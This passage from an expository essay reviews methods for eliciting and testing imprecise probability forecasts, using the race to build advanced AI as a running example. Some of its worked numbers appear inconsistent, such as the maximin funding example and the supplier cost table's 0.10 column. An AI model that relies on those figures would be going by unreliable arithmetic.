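*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) starts with another impossibility result. It defines a score as proper only if the sincere report has at least as good an expected score as any other report under *every* probability in the forecaster's range. For a forecaster with vacuous bounds, that range includes certainty that A wins and certainty that A loses, so "0 to 1" must score at least as well as "0.40" in either outcome. But for a forecaster whose probability is exactly 0.40, "0.40" must have at least as good an expected score as "0 to 1". Both conditions can hold only if the two reports always get the same score. The same reasoning extends to other reports,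 so a proper score can't depend on what the forecaster reports.

They argue that the problem arises because different probabilities in a forecaster's range make different reports best, and she can't choose between those reports on her own. The person who will use the forecast can help by telling her how he will turn her range into a decision. He then pays her a fixed fee plus a share of what the decision earns.

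The government programme costs $65 million and saves $100 million if an American developer is first, and the forecaster's range for an American winner is 0.55 to 0.90. If an official announces that he will use maximin, he won't fund the programme, because it loses $10 million on average at her lower end of 0.55. Reports of 0.55–0.90, 0.55–0.60 and a plain 0.55 all lead to the same decision, and therefore to the same payment. The forecaster gains nothing by lying, but she also has no incentive to report her upper bound truthfully. Singh and colleagues prove that this method is proper, but never strictly proper if the announced rule respects every preference that holds at all probabilities in the range. Their result also covers a family of scores developed by Jason Konek, which use a weighted average of the best and worst expected results.

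An official can make the score strictly proper by choosing the rule at random and keeping it secret. In a simplified version, he tosses a coin after receiving the report and bases the payment on the lower end of the range if it lands heads and the upper end if it lands tails. He also needs enough possible actions that each probability has its own best action. If the forecaster judges the heads payment as though the chance were 0.55 and the tails payment as though it were 0.90, she does best by reporting those two numbers. In the full version, the official chooses at random from every way of weighting the probabilities in the set.

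The proof is correct under those assumptions, but they are demanding. The forecaster has to judge her own expected payment by whichever rule the official draws. If she instead privately used 0.70 for both payments, she would expect to earn the most by reporting 0.70 as both ends of her range. The official also has to either know what each action would have been worth once the winner is known, or let the random draw decide what he does. A government would probably refuse to choose between cautious and optimistic readings of a forecast by coin toss.

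Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, three of whom worked on the 2012 result, have since found a way to use ordinary scores. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), the forecaster faces a strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, and identifies every single-number forecast that her decision rule allows. If she follows Levi's rule of E-admissibility, those forecasts are exactly the probabilities she hasn't ruled out. The method also detects gaps. In an example from Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, a coin comes from a factory that makes only coins with a 1/4 or 3/4 chance of heads, and the method would return those two numbers and nothing between them.

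Under maximin, however, the method returns a single number. With the Brier score, that number is the one closest to 0.50 in the forecaster's range, so forecasters with ranges of 0.30–0.50 and 0.10–0.70 would both report 0.50. The method also relies on the forecaster to list her acceptable forecasts honestly. The score applies only to a forecast she submits, so leaving acceptable forecasts off her list or adding unacceptable ones doesn't affect her score.

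Asking the forecaster to trade isn't a reliable alternative. Schervish and colleagues consider someone who must quote a buying price and a selling price to an expert who already knows the answer. A buying price above 0 or a selling price below 1 gives the expert a chance to profit at her expense, so her only safe quote is to buy at 0 and sell at 1. A forecaster who suspected that her trading partner worked at lab A might therefore quote the vacuous bounds 0 and 1 even if she knew a great deal.

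### When a range leads to better decisions

In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) work on machine learning, where a system makes many forecasts from data. They judge a forecast by the losses of a user who follows it, assuming the user chooses by maximin. They assume that the true chances vary from case to case within some set, and judge the forecaster by her worst expected result over that set.

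This invented example shows how a range can help. A supplier must choose between building a factory near lab A, building one near A's rivals, and leasing space near both. A factory near the winner costs nothing extra, while one in the wrong place wastes $100 million. Leasing costs $55 million whoever wins. The table gives the expected cost of each option, in millions of dollars, if A's chance of winning is between 0.10 and 0.70.

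| Choice | A's chance is 0.10 | A's chance is 0.50 | A's chance is 0.70 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build near A | 90 | 50 | 30 | 90 |
| Build near its rivals | 10 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Lease near both | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

No single probability would lead the supplier to lease, because one of the factories always has an expected cost of $50 million or less. The range leads to leasing, which has the best worst case. (If the supplier could toss a coin between the two factories, the expected cost would be $50 million whatever A's chance was, and leasing would lose its advantage.)

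Fröhlich and Williamson prove that, by their measure, reporting the true set of chances always does at least as well as any other report. For every loss function, though, there is some set for which a single probability does equally well. But if a report really differs from the true set, some user would do better with the true set. A forecaster who doesn't know who will read her forecast therefore has a reason to give the full range.

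They also find that a forecast can score well without being well calibrated. In their account, a forecaster is calibrated if she could insure users against their losses, at prices based on her own forecasts, and break even in the worst case. With single probabilities, the best-scoring forecast is also calibrated. With ranges, the forecast that leads to the best decisions may underestimate the losses from those decisions.

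These results depend on having many cases and users whose losses are known. Both are common in machine learning, but the race between A, B, C and Other will happen only once, and the readers of its forecasts will want very different things.

### Testing Belief and Plausibility

The impossibility result also applies to belief functions. A report on whether A wins, such as Belief 0.35 and Plausibility 0.85, has two ends that can move separately, so one can construct the same loop. With four actors, the forecaster can distribute mass over fifteen sets of actors, while the race has only four possible outcomes.

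A tester also has to know what the numbers mean. Suppose a forecaster assessed many leaked documents and each time gave one lab a Belief of 0.35 and a Plausibility of 0.85.

| What the forecaster means | What a tester should check |
|---|---|
| Bounds on the probability that the lab wins | Whether such labs win between 35% and 85% of the time |
| The chance that the document proves the lab will win | Whether about 35% of the documents turn out to be genuine and to come from that lab |
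| An opinion that she converts into a betting probability | The Brier or log score of the betting probability |

These checks can disagree. In Shafer's example, Fred's remark that the streets are slippery could have a Belief of 0.80 but a probability of 0.50. Checking how often such unlikely claims come true would count against the 0.80, while checking how often Fred speaks carefully would support it.

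An advantage of checking the documents is that a tester can sometimes discover where one came from long before anyone reaches the milestone. Mass assigned to groups is also fairly easy to test. If the forecaster repeatedly gives "A or B" a Belief of 0.75 and means it as a lower bound, one of the pair should win at least 75% of the time. A tester can check this without knowing how she would divide the mass between A and B.

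### What forecasters can test before the race ends

An April 2026 review from the research organisation RAND found that AGI forecasting "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". The review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues' *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is mainly about when AGI will arrive rather than who will build it. It describes a large expert survey whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. Since neither date has arrived, nobody can say which group of experts was closer. (Language models wrote most of the review's text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

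Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. To apply this to the question of who will be first, organisers could ask forecasters every three months which developer will lead each of ten benchmarks at the end of the next quarter. That would produce forty results a year. Before each round, they would have to fix the list of named developers, the test set-up and the meaning of "Other".

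*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a simple test for ranges over many questions:

sum of the lower ends ≤ number of events that happen ≤ sum of the upper ends

If a forecaster gives a range of 0.30–0.50 to an event in each of a hundred questions, she passes when between 30 and 50 of the events happen. The next table shows her chance of passing if the questions are independent and every event has the same true probability.

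| True chance of each event | 20 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57% | 54% |
| 40% | 75% | 97% |
| 60% | 24% | 3% |

With a hundred questions, a tester would usually catch a forecaster whose upper bound was ten points too low, but with twenty the tester would miss the error about a quarter of the time. A forecaster whose lower bound is exactly right fails nearly half the time even with a hundred questions, so the tester should allow a margin for chance.

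Opposite errors can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.80–0.90 to each of ten events that never happen and 0–0.10 to each of ten others that all happen. Her lower ends add up to 8 and her upper ends to 10. Ten events happen, so she passes even though her forecasts were wrong every time. A tester should therefore check high forecasts separately from low ones, and "Other" separately from the named labs.

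Vacuous bounds, such as "0 to 1", always pass, so the tester also needs to measure usefulness. The tester could record what the forecaster would have earned by buying tickets priced below her lower bound and selling those priced above her upper bound. A forecaster who always gave vacuous bounds would never trade and would earn nothing. Offering a prize for the narrowest ranges that pass would be riskier, because it would again tempt forecasters to hide their ignorance, although ranges that are too narrow might fail the test.

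Testing a range for Other takes many questions. In the invented race, the forecaster's range for Other is 0.05 to 0.25. If she gave the same range on forty independent short-term questions and no outsider won any of them, her lower bound could still be right, because a true chance of 5% on each question would produce that result 13% of the time. It would take about sixty questions without an outsider winning to bring that probability below 5%. The outsider's win in the 2025 ARC Prize question is a single result in such a test.

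Real questions about AI leadership aren't independent either, since one strong model can top several benchmarks and stay there for months. Epoch's index had only ten unbroken spells in the lead in three and a half years, and at that rate collecting a hundred would take about thirty-five years. Using many benchmarks from different fields would help, but forty results a year would probably provide far less information than forty independent ones.

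Predicting next quarter's leader is also a different task. Someone may do it well just by knowing the main labs' release schedules, which would be little help in assessing a company that might enter the race in three years. Questions with longer deadlines, such as who will first reach a stated score within two years, would be closer to the real problem. Organisers who want results by 2028 would need to start asking them now.
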